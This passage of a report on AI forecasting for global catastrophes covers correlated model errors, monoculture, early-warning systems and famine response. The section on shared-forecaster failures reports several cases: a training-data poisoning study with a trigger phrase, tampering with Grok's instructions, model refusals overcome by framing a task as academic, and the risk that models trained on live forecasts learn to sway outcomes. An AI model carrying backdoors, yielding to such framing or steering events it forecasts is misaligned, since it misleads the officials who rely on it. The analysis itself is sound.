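| Correlation of errors | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit |
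|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The same problem makes a second system's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose one disease outbreak in ten is dangerous, and an AI system flags 80% of dangerous outbreaks and 20% of harmless ones. If it flags an outbreak, the chance that the outbreak is dangerous is 31%. If an equally good system with independent errors also flags it, the chance rises to 64%. If the second system merely repeats the first one's answer half the time, the chance rises only to 40%, and if it always does so, the chance stays at 31%.

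Two AI forecasters can produce nearly the same forecasts without communicating. They may use the same underlying model, have been trained on much the same text, or find the same few articles when they search. Finding the same articles is especially likely for questions about global catastrophes, because few people have published estimates on them.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

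In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

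Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a customer using one to check the other would have had no warning that their wrong answers would match.

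Some of this agreement doesn't require a shared origin. People and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. If an answer key contains mistakes, the best models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, they also stop making careless mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes are on questions that are hard for everyone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula above to nine models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right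 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that nine equally accurate independent judges would have achieved.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

That correlation overstates how far the models share mistakes, because forecasts of the same event are judged against the same outcome. If two forecasters correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. But luck doesn't explain why all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were older models, and none could search for news.

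Forecasts from models built by people can share errors too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models that contributed to a common set of Covid-19 forecasts in the United States. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, combining the forecasts should have brought a 97% improvement. The actual improvement was 34%.

### Why a team of 274 bots did worse than a team of ten

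In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, with a score of −0.26, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse.

The large team did worse because it included many weaker bots. Similarity among its members can't explain the result alone, because correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding equally good forecasters but don't make the average worse.

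Even so, the weaker bots probably erred in similar ways, for example by staying too close to 50%. If their errors had been independent and had not leaned in one direction, most would have cancelled out, and a team of 274 could have been very accurate. In spring, Metaculus itself ran 65 of the bots, all with the same prompt. The best bots had much in common too. Of the independent bot makers who answered a survey that season, the ten with the highest scores had all used a recent GPT-5 model for their final forecasts.

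To measure the value of diversity, Metaculus would need to compare teams of equal size and individual skill, some using one model and others using several.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field contains the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces.

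In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Suppose only one candidate is outstanding. A firm's own staff rank that person first 70% of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms does so 85% of the time. For simplicity, if the outstanding candidate isn't ranked first, that person is too far down the list to be hired.

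| Method | Chance that either firm hires the best candidate | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 91% | 45.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 85% | 42.5% |
| One uses each | 95.5% | 55.25% with the algorithm, 40.25% with staff |

Each firm improves its own chance by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, both do worse than if neither had, because the second firm only gets the next name on the same list and cannot correct the algorithm's mistake.

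The same numbers would apply if two health agencies could each investigate only one of many clusters of illness, and one cluster was the start of a pandemic. If both agencies follow the same AI ranking, they find that cluster 85% of the time. If one relies on its own staff instead, the chance that at least one agency finds it rises to 95.5%, assuming that the staff and the AI make independent mistakes.

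Kim and colleagues simulated a larger job market, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. Even when 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But if donors used language models to decide which dangers to study, some could likewise fall below every donor's cut-off.

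This theory applies best where people have to divide their attention or compete for something scarce. If ten cities use the same accurate flood forecast, none of them takes anything from the others. The losses may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare can be lost in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. That doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed only that a loss can occur. Neither model includes catastrophes, which a single shared mistake could be enough to cause.

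### Four ways a shared forecaster can fail

**An outage during a crisis.** On 18 November 2025, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Different companies make the two chatbots, but both depended on Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. According to Cloudflare, a database change doubled the size of a file that its servers use to recognise bots, and the servers' software could not handle the larger file. Its engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, but until then, switching from one chatbot to the other might not have helped.

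A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. Everyone notices an outage, but outages are more likely to coincide with a crisis, when people most need a forecast, than if they happened at random. A war can bring cyberattacks and power cuts, and a frightening disease outbreak can send millions of people to the same service.

A shared blind spot may go unnoticed until it is too late, because people would check one AI system against another and find that they agree. Examples include forecasters' underestimates of AI progress and the tendency of more capable language models to extend exponential growth too far.

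Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI reviewer could approve a faulty pandemic forecast for the same reason. Low error correlations on ordinary questions can't rule this out, since models with fairly independent errors about elections may still all rely on the same paper about nuclear winter.

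An attacker can feed false information to many AI forecasters at once by altering a source they all read. In November 2025, someone made an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of the front line in Ukraine, 404 Media reported. The edit showed a Russian advance near the town of Myrnohrad. People on Polymarket had bet on whether Russia would capture the town, and the map determined who won. The Institute removed the edit within hours, but any AI forecaster that consulted the map before then would have read the same false information, whichever model it used.

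An attacker can also try to change the model itself. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for small and larger models. Gibberish is easy to spot, and it would be harder to make a model consistently underestimate the military threat from one country. But an attacker who succeeded would gain more if governments relied heavily on the same forecaster.

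A company or state that runs an AI forecaster can change its answers without feeding it false information. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed because the replies were odd, but they would have had little chance of noticing an instruction to lower all the chatbot's probability estimates for a particular war by a third.

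The operator also decides who can use the system and which questions it answers. Douven (2026) asked 15 models for forecasts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, and a small Llama model at first refused 23% of the questions because they were politically sensitive. A short explanation that the task was an academic exercise overcame most of the refusals. A company might have good reasons to block detailed questions about pathogens, but a health ministry that depended on its model would then need another source. Questions can also reveal secrets to the operator, as when a government repeatedly asks how a rival would respond to a blockade it is considering.

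### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about what people will do can affect what they do. It is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted event more likely. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example from 1948, a rumour that a sound bank will fail leads its depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

A self-defeating forecast makes the event it predicts less likely. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow it. The estimate helped to change policy, and the government imposed a lockdown a week later. Far fewer people died in that first wave, but this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because it applied only if nobody acted.

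A simple model shows why it matters how many people trust the same forecaster. Suppose two rival countries have a 5% chance of war if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast of *p* leads them to prepare for war, which adds 0.8 × *s* × *p* to the chance, where *s* is the share of decision-makers who follow that forecaster. The forecast is accurate only if it already allows for its own effect:

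*p* = 0.05 + 0.8*sp*, so *p* = 0.05/(1 − 0.8*s*)

The accurate forecast of war is 6.25% if a quarter of decision-makers follow the forecaster, and 25% if all of them do. In the second case, the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, since war would follow a quarter of its 25% forecasts. Its calibration would not reveal that the forecasts were causing most of those wars.

The effect of a self-defeating forecast also grows as more people follow it. Suppose an epidemic has a 40% chance of becoming severe without precautions, and precautions lower that chance by the forecast probability multiplied by the share of decision-makers who follow the forecast. The accurate forecast is then 32% when a quarter of them follow it and 20% when all of them do. Relying on many forecasters who disagreed would weaken both effects, because people would react to different numbers and some of their reactions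 would cancel out. That would help in the war example but do harm in the epidemic one.

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast could prove accurate. If everyone trusts the same AI system, a forecast that a bank has a 1% chance of failing might keep depositors calm, while a forecast of 95% would start a run. The forecast would then partly determine the outcome, and a good accuracy score would not show whether a different forecast would have led to a better one. Chandak and colleagues trained on questions about past events, which gives a model no reward for influencing outcomes because they have already happened. Training on live forecasts that people act on could reward a model for influencing what happens.

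### The case for a shared forecaster

A shared forecaster can also prevent disasters by settling expectations. Suppose two rival countries will each mobilise their troops if they think the chance of an attack exceeds 20%. One country's forecaster estimates 30%, and the other's estimates 10%. The first country mobilises, the second sees this, and the danger becomes real. If both trusted a single forecaster that publicly estimated 10%, neither would mobilise, and each would know that the other had no reason to.

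Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* describes a precedent from negotiations in the 1970s over mining the deep seabed. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted mining companies to pay $60 million per site in advance, and the United States wanted no such fee. Both sides came to accept an economic model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model indicated that India's proposal would make mining almost impossible to finance but that companies could afford some initial fee, and both sides changed their positions.

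Rival governments would find it much harder to agree on a forecast of war than on the finances of a mine, and each has secrets that would change the forecast. Each would probably distrust a system that the other's companies controlled. An open model might work better, because each side could run it on its own computers, examine its sources and check that both copies gave the same answers. Even then, if the shared model wrongly estimated a 25% chance of war, it would lead both countries to mobilise.

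Sharing a leading AI system may also give a small country that can't afford its own team of analysts much better forecasts than it could produce alone. That benefit has to be weighed against the loss of diversity.

### What more independence would cost

Using different models can improve accuracy. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one of them. On 113 Metaculus questions, the best combination used two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading commercial models. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% scores zero and perfect foresight scores 100,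 while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

These differences are small, and the researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on. Douven avoided that problem by using older questions to fit a formula for combining 15 models, then testing it on 94 newer ones. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's accuracy had little effect on its weight. It had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so this evidence for diversity comes from models that, without search, knew very little about the questions.

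Averaging in a weaker but different system helps only if that system is accurate enough. Suppose the best available system has a Brier score of 0.060, and its errors have a correlation of 0.95 with those of a near-copy. Averaging the two gives 0.0585. Averaging the best system with a weaker one that scores 0.080, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.6 with its own, gives a better score of 0.056. If the weaker system scored above about 0.091, though, an equal average would be less accurate than the best system alone. Kohli's panel was similarly less accurate than the best model on one set of questions, where the panel was right 78% of the time and the model 84%.

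Different sources may matter as much as different models. Using separate sources would have helped against the false map of Ukraine, while using separate models would not. Metaculus found that winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, although the winners may also have been better in other ways. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that giving each AI agent different evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions when the agents confer. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

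Open records would make manipulation and hidden control easier to detect. A public body could require each forecaster to save its forecast with the date, the model version, the instructions and the sources. Investigators could then spot a sudden change in all the forecasts about one country and look for the cause. After the Grok incident, xAI published the chatbot's instructions. Keeping records would not make forecasts less accurate, but publishing them immediately could, because other forecasters might copy them and attackers would learn which sources to target. Publishing the records some weeks later would avoid most of this, though it would also delay the discovery of tampering.

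Human forecasters are the obvious fallback in an outage, and they may also notice what the models miss. But people may share some of the models' blind spots, because the models learned from human writing. Spiro compared average errors on five topics and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' errors and those human forecasters made before ChatGPT, though with only five topics this could be chance.

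People can also lose their independence by consulting AI. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared and found no clear sign that the models had influenced Metaculus users. But the study compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after January 2023, when few people could have relied on ChatGPT for long. It also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it provides little evidence about forecasters in 2026.

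To stay independent and keep its skills, a fallback team would have to make some of its forecasts without using AI or seeing anyone else's AI forecasts. Those forecasts would often be less accurate than the AI's, but they could still improve the combined result. In the example of the two health agencies, the pair did best when one relied on its own staff, although that agency was less likely to find the outbreak itself than if it had used the AI. Few agencies would volunteer for that role, so governments that want an independent check would probably have to pay for one.

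## Do better warnings lead to earlier action?

Better warnings save lives only if someone acts on them in time, and often nobody does. Forecasters predicted a crisis in Somalia eleven months before the United Nations declared a famine there in July 2011, yet about 258,000 people died. AI helps early-warning systems cover more places and detect some crises sooner, but it does little to shorten the delay between a warning and a response. Some aid agencies have shortened that delay by agreeing in advance to release money as soon as a forecast passes a threshold.

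### Forecasting political violence

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Every month it forecasts how many people will die in fighting that involves a government, up to three years ahead. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, it also makes these forecasts for 55-by-55-kilometre squares in Africa and the Middle East.

*ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version for Africa that combined 16 models. Most were random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The models drew on different data, including past violence, political institutions, poverty and health indicators, coups, elections, protests, droughts and fighting in neighbouring countries. The researchers trained every model separately for each number of months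 ahead and gave more weight to those that had forecast well that far ahead. Recent violence was the best predictor for the next few months, while slow-changing social and economic conditions mattered more for forecasts three years ahead.

That version had an average Brier score of 0.075 for predicting whether fighting would kill anyone in a given country and month between 2016 and 2018, compared with 0.097 for its predecessor. But wars tend to continue and peaceful countries tend to stay peaceful, so even a crude forecast can score well. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. In *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a model that used only past patterns of violence nearly matched the best version of VIEWS over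 36 months and beat it over the first three.

PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Repeating the previous year's list might have been about as accurate. In late 2025, the ten countries forecast to have the most deaths in 2026 included Ukraine, Sudan and Nigeria but not Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. New wars, which would include a war between great powers, are the hardest to forecast.

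A single number also leaves out the most important part of such a forecast, the chance of a very high death toll. An average of 1.2 deaths a month can mean one or two deaths in nearly every month, or a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues therefore asked 13 teams to forecast the whole range of possible death tolls.

Forecasts for small areas can lead agencies to send help to the wrong places. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the border between Kenya and Somalia, but only seven squares had that many. An agency that sent staff to all 19 would have sent them to at least 12 unnecessarily. The example comes from *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a competing method, so it may not be typical.

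### Finding outbreaks in the news

EPIWATCH, developed at the University of New South Wales, looks for disease outbreaks that have begun but health authorities have not yet reported. Its software searches news sites and other public sources in many languages and picks out diseases, places and numbers of cases. Epidemiologists check the results, and the software learns from their corrections.

Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues used EPIWATCH to find 310 outbreaks whose cause was then unknown (*Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*, 2025). Three months later, only about 14% had a recorded cause. In August 2022, EPIWATCH picked up reports of three patients with severe pneumonia in Tucumán, Argentina, about a week before the province notified the World Health Organization (WHO). The cause was later found to be *Legionella* bacteria.

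This one-week lead was measured against the official notification. Local doctors already knew about the patients by the time the news reported them, so the gain was mainly for people elsewhere. Most unexplained outbreaks also don't become pandemics. When Honeyman and colleagues could find a cause, it was most often norovirus, and in two outbreaks it was carbon monoxide poisoning.

Other results vary widely. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* cites a system that caught 83% of outbreaks, with a median lead of 9.3 days over official confirmation, but warns against expecting the same elsewhere. When evaluators used reports from two other news-scanning systems to look for 238 influenza epidemics, they found about three-quarters of them, but only 9% within two weeks of the start.

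Health agencies are nevertheless detecting outbreaks faster. An official at WHO's African office credits better epidemic intelligence with cutting detection time from seven days to two, according to ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). WHO (2026) wants every country to be able to detect a new threat within 24 hours by 2030.

### Warnings about several dangers at once

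VIEWS and EPIWATCH each cover one kind of danger. *Preparing for a future of interconnected shocks*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's review of AI for events such as floods, conflicts and epidemics, finds that most tools for predicting hazards likewise deal with a single hazard or account for others only indirectly. They estimate what will happen, where and when, but seldom why, or what would happen if someone intervened. One exception modelled how a sudden loss of fertiliser and other farm supplies would affect harvests, which is part of how a distant war could cause hunger.

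The review also finds that the data come disproportionately from rich, well-monitored regions. A system may therefore work worst where people are most vulnerable. Limited language coverage is part of the problem, and it is fairly easy to fix. EPIWATCH began searching in Nepali in 2021, and Nepali articles soon supplied a large share of its reports from Nepal.

The review concludes that people rarely use AI openly in decisions about interconnected shocks. Officials have to make morally difficult decisions quickly and with poor information, and they may not trust a system whose reasoning they can't check.

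Reichstein and colleagues (2025) propose a more integrated system for climate risks. It would combine AI weather models with models of land, buildings and populations, so that a warning could describe the likely damage as well as the storm. They also want forecasts for the coming decade and AI models that represent causes. A model trained on past droughts in which foreign aid arrived may learn that droughts of a certain severity kill few people. If donors then stop sending aid, the model will badly underestimate the deaths unless it represents the effect of the aid. The proposal is sensible, but it is a research plan, and no one has tested such a system in a crisis.

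### Where the response breaks down

A warning leads to help only if six steps succeed: someone notices the signs, someone turns them into a forecast, officials believe it, one of them has the authority to act, the money arrives, and people deliver the help. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, help arrives in time in only 26% of cases. Perfect detection and forecasting would raise this to 41%, while perfecting the other four steps would raise it to 64%. In practice, the steps are not equally reliable, but in Somalia in 2011 the later ones clearly failed.

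The warnings came from a Somali food security unit run by the UN and from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in the 1980s. FEWS NET relies mainly on human analysts, who use satellite images, crop reports and market prices.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET forecasts poor rains |
| November 2010 | FEWS NET issues a food security alert, and the UN appeals for money |
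| March 2011 | Forecasters specifically warn of famine |
| July 2011 | The UN declares famine in parts of southern Somalia |

*USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (Center for Global Development, 2011) reports the August forecast, and *When early warning is not enough* (FEWS NET, 2012) describes the March warning, which came four months before the declaration. The forecasters also organised meetings with aid agencies in February, March and May. "The technology has outpaced the response systems," said Chris Funk, a FEWS NET climatologist quoted in Third World Resurgence.

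Many officials still underestimated the crisis. ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, explains that aid agencies' assessments counted only people who needed help at the time and did not consider forecasts. As a result, the November appeal asked for too little. The armed group al-Shabaab, which controlled much of the south, had also banned many aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism laws made others afraid to work there. Large-scale funding came only after the declaration.

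An estimated 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012. About half were children under five, according to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). Deaths peaked between May and October 2011, so many people had died before famine was declared. Chatham House found that late responses had been typical of food emergencies in the region for three decades. Donors had responded by paying for better warning systems, but the delays continued.

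In February 2017 the UN again warned of famine in Somalia. This time donors gave more than $1 billion over the year, and by midyear agencies were helping about three million people a month with food or cash. The UN never declared a famine. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine later estimated about 45,000 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, roughly a sixth of the earlier toll.

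The faster response probably explains much of the difference, but world food prices were also lower than in 2011, and agencies could reach more of the country. Still, the comparison suggests that warnings no earlier than those of 2011 can be enough if donors believe them and pay for a response. Donors' memory of 2011 may have persuaded them more than any improvement in the forecasts could have.

With Covid-19, both detection and response failed. Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, searched for reports of pneumonia from before 31 December 2019, when China notified WHO. They found 11 from the last three months of the year, compared with 12 a year earlier, so there was no increase to suggest an outbreak. One report described a patient with severe unexplained pneumonia who had been flown to Wuhan by helicopter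 in November. They also found a headline from 26 December about a suspected new coronavirus, but the link no longer worked. The researchers suspect censorship, which would hide an outbreak from any system that relies on published news.

WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments in Europe and the Americas waited until March to impose strong measures. If cases double every five days, they multiply by about 2.6 in a week and by more than 300 in six weeks. Detecting the outbreak a week sooner would have helped, but governments could have done far more good by acting on what they already knew at the end of January.

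### Famine warning since the American aid cuts

In early 2025, the Trump administration froze foreign aid, which shut FEWS NET down for about six months. Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts* reports that it was working at reduced capacity after it came back online. It has published nothing on hunger in Gaza since autumn 2025, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

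In summer 2026, FEWS NET also stopped updating its reports on Somalia and left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its August outlook. The administration had earlier cut aid to all three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International and a former American aid official, accused the government of hiding the damage its cuts had done. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, cost, access and policy priorities. On 31 August it told NPR that reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

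Losing data can make hunger appear to fall. The World Food Programme's global count of people facing food insecurity dropped from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025. The programme, quoted by the Center for Global Development, said this was mainly because it had data from fewer countries. AI can fill some gaps with satellite images, but without surveys on the ground nobody can check whether its estimates are right.

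Funding for the response has shrunk even more. The United States froze nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia in January 2026, after accusing Somali officials of seizing food aid and destroying a warehouse. The World Food Programme had been feeding about two million Somalis a month with American help. By August, Konyndyk said, it was feeding 350,000, on half rations. In spring, aid had reached only 12% of the people facing crisis levels of hunger or worse, according to ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026).

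In April 2026, FEWS NET warned in *Bay Bakool agropastoral areas face risk of Famine if gu rains underperform* (2026) that two farming areas in southern Somalia were at risk. By September, the IPC, the international body that classifies food crises, had found a risk of famine among displaced people around the city of Baidoa if El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, caused severe flooding. The floods did not come, and by November the IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) no longer projected a risk of famine there, although it still projected that 5.3 million people across the country would face a food crisis. The September warning wasn't wrong, because it described a plausible worst case, but a donor who had paid for a response to it might remember it as a false alarm.

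### When is a forecast worth having?

A forecast has value only if it could change what someone does. Suppose an aid agency can send food early for $10 million. Famine strikes in one season out of ten, and when it does, early food would prevent $50 million in harm. Without a forecast, the agency should wait, because waiting leads to an average of $5 million in preventable harm a season, while sending food every season costs $10 million. Sending food early is worthwhile only when the chance of famine exceeds 20%.

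Now suppose the agency gets a warning system that catches 80% of famines. Its value depends on how often it gives an alarm in seasons without one:

| False alarms, as a share of famine-free seasons | Chance of famine after an alarm | Best response to an alarm | Average cost per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning system | | | $5 million |
| 10% | 47% | Send food | $2.7 million |
| 35% | 20.3% | Send food | $4.95 million |
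| 40% | 18% | Wait | $5 million |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the system is worth $2.3 million a season. At 35%, the cost of unnecessary shipments cancels nearly all the benefit. At 40%, the system is worth nothing because the agency should wait whether or not there is an alarm, even though an alarm still almost doubles the estimated chance of famine.

A forecast can also be worthless because early action is so cheap that the agency should take it whatever the forecast. If sending food cost $1 million, the agency should do it every season. Even when the best of these systems gives no alarm, there is a 2.4% chance of famine, so sending food prevents $1.2 million worth of harm on average. Even a perfect forecast is also worthless to the agency if it can get money only after a famine begins.

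Buyers of a warning system therefore need to know what its error rates mean. OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory, describes VIEWS as typically catching 95% of country-months in conflict "with only 35% false positives". If that means 35% of all alarms were false, it's a good record. If it means the system gave alarms in 35% of peaceful country-months, then 71% of its alarms were false, assuming 13% of country-months had conflict.

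Acting on a very small probability of global catastrophe can make sense. Spending $10 billion on preparation that would prevent $10 trillion of harm is worthwhile whenever the chance of the disaster exceeds 0.1%. But at that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 alarms would be false, and few governments would keep paying after ten false alarms.

### Releasing money automatically

Anticipatory action is meant to settle disagreements before a crisis. An agency, a donor and forecasters agree on a threshold, a plan and a budget, and the money is released once the forecast passes the threshold.

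In July 2020, when forecasts showed severe flooding ahead on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of 23,434 poor households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got no money. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets.

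This comparison mostly shows the value of receiving money at all, and provides little evidence about the value of receiving it early. The researchers did find some evidence that households did better when the money came even a day sooner. In northeast Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee and the International Food Policy Research Institute tested timing more directly by randomly assigning households to receive cash before or after a flood's peak. Those paid early took more precautions and invested more in productive assets.

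Floods suit this approach because weather models can forecast them days ahead, agencies know who lives by the river, and cash helps a poor household even if no flood comes, which makes false alarms less wasteful. Better AI weather models could give agencies more time. Automatic release still depends on somebody having set the money aside, so a threshold can't make up for a donor that has withdrawn from a country.

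Such a plan is much harder to write for a war or a pandemic. Closing a border or mobilising troops because of a forecast does great harm if the forecast is wrong, and mobilising can help cause the war. Governments could more safely agree to release money for measures that would be useful anyway, such as buying grain reserves when the forecast risk of a major war rises, or expanding laboratory testing when several systems report the same unexplained pneumonia. They would have to choose the thresholds knowing that most alarms would be false.

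## Can technical tools reduce risks that have social causes?

Critics of technical approaches to global catastrophic risk argue that forecasting can limit harm but does not remove its causes, much as a grain reserve limits the hunger that a war causes but does not make the war less likely. In their view, states build weapons because they fear each other and companies sell fossil fuels because it is profitable, and a more accurate forecast changes neither. Others think AI could also address some of the causes by helping governments negotiate and monitor one another. Versions of this dispute go back about sixty years.

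### Weinberg's technological fix

A technological fix is a technical remedy for a problem that has social or political causes. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term in 1965 (Johnston 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). Many people now use it as an insult, but Weinberg defended the idea in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966).

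Weinberg argued that social problems are slow to solve because they arise from the harmful behaviour of many people, all of whom have to be persuaded to stop. Building the atomic bomb was simple to organise by comparison, once President Roosevelt had decided on it. A technology that makes persuasion unnecessary can therefore work faster. For example, safer cars protect people who insist on driving drunk. A woman has to accept an intrauterine device only once, whereas she has to decide to take the pill every day. Weinberg also proposed nuclear plants that desalinate seawater for dry regions, so that Californians could keep their lawns without taking anyone else's water.

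The boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which Weinberg thought had made large-scale war less likely without making anyone more tolerant, because leaders want to survive. But this peace was "metastable", meaning that a large enough disturbance could end it. An attacker still had a great advantage, and the gap between rich and poor countries remained. Weinberg proposed technical fixes for these problems too, namely civil defence and cheap nuclear energy for poor countries. Civil defence can backfire while the underlying rivalry continues, because a government that sees its rival building shelters may conclude that the rival expects to survive a war and is preparing to start one.

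Weinberg expected huge nuclear desalination plants within ten to twenty years. Desalination has spread, but mostly without reactors, and the water is still too expensive for most farming.

Weinberg conceded that technology would never replace social change. Technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to create new problems, but they "buy time" for reform. According to Newberry's *Technological Fix*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a similar case in 1968 for treating the symptoms of social problems. The extra time helps only if people use it for reform. Nuclear deterrence has now provided sixty years, but the number of states with nuclear weapons has risen from five when Weinberg wrote to nine.

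### Three rules for when a fix works

In 2008 the science policy researchers Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for recognising problems that a technology can largely solve. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology itself carries most of the cause and effect that leads from the problem to the solution.
2. People can judge its effects by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria.
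3. Researchers can improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three conditions. After an injection, protection depends mostly on the immune system, so vaccines succeed even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Anyone can measure their effect by counting cases of the disease before and after vaccination. Vaccines have also existed for more than two centuries, so researchers have had a working technology to improve. Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with the teaching of reading, which depends on training, incentives and organisation. No teaching method has become dominant, and the two researchers find no compelling evidence that reading instruction has improved even over a century.

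Vaccines can also work when countries are hostile to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, while their rivalry continued.

Technical tools leave social weaknesses in place. In *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees credits science with rescuing the world from Covid-19, but adds that countries would have coped far better with more international planning. *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech* (Jasanoff, 2021) contrasts American subsidies for vaccine makers with decades of alleged underinvestment in nursing homes. People in badly run homes were dying long before the first vaccine was ready.

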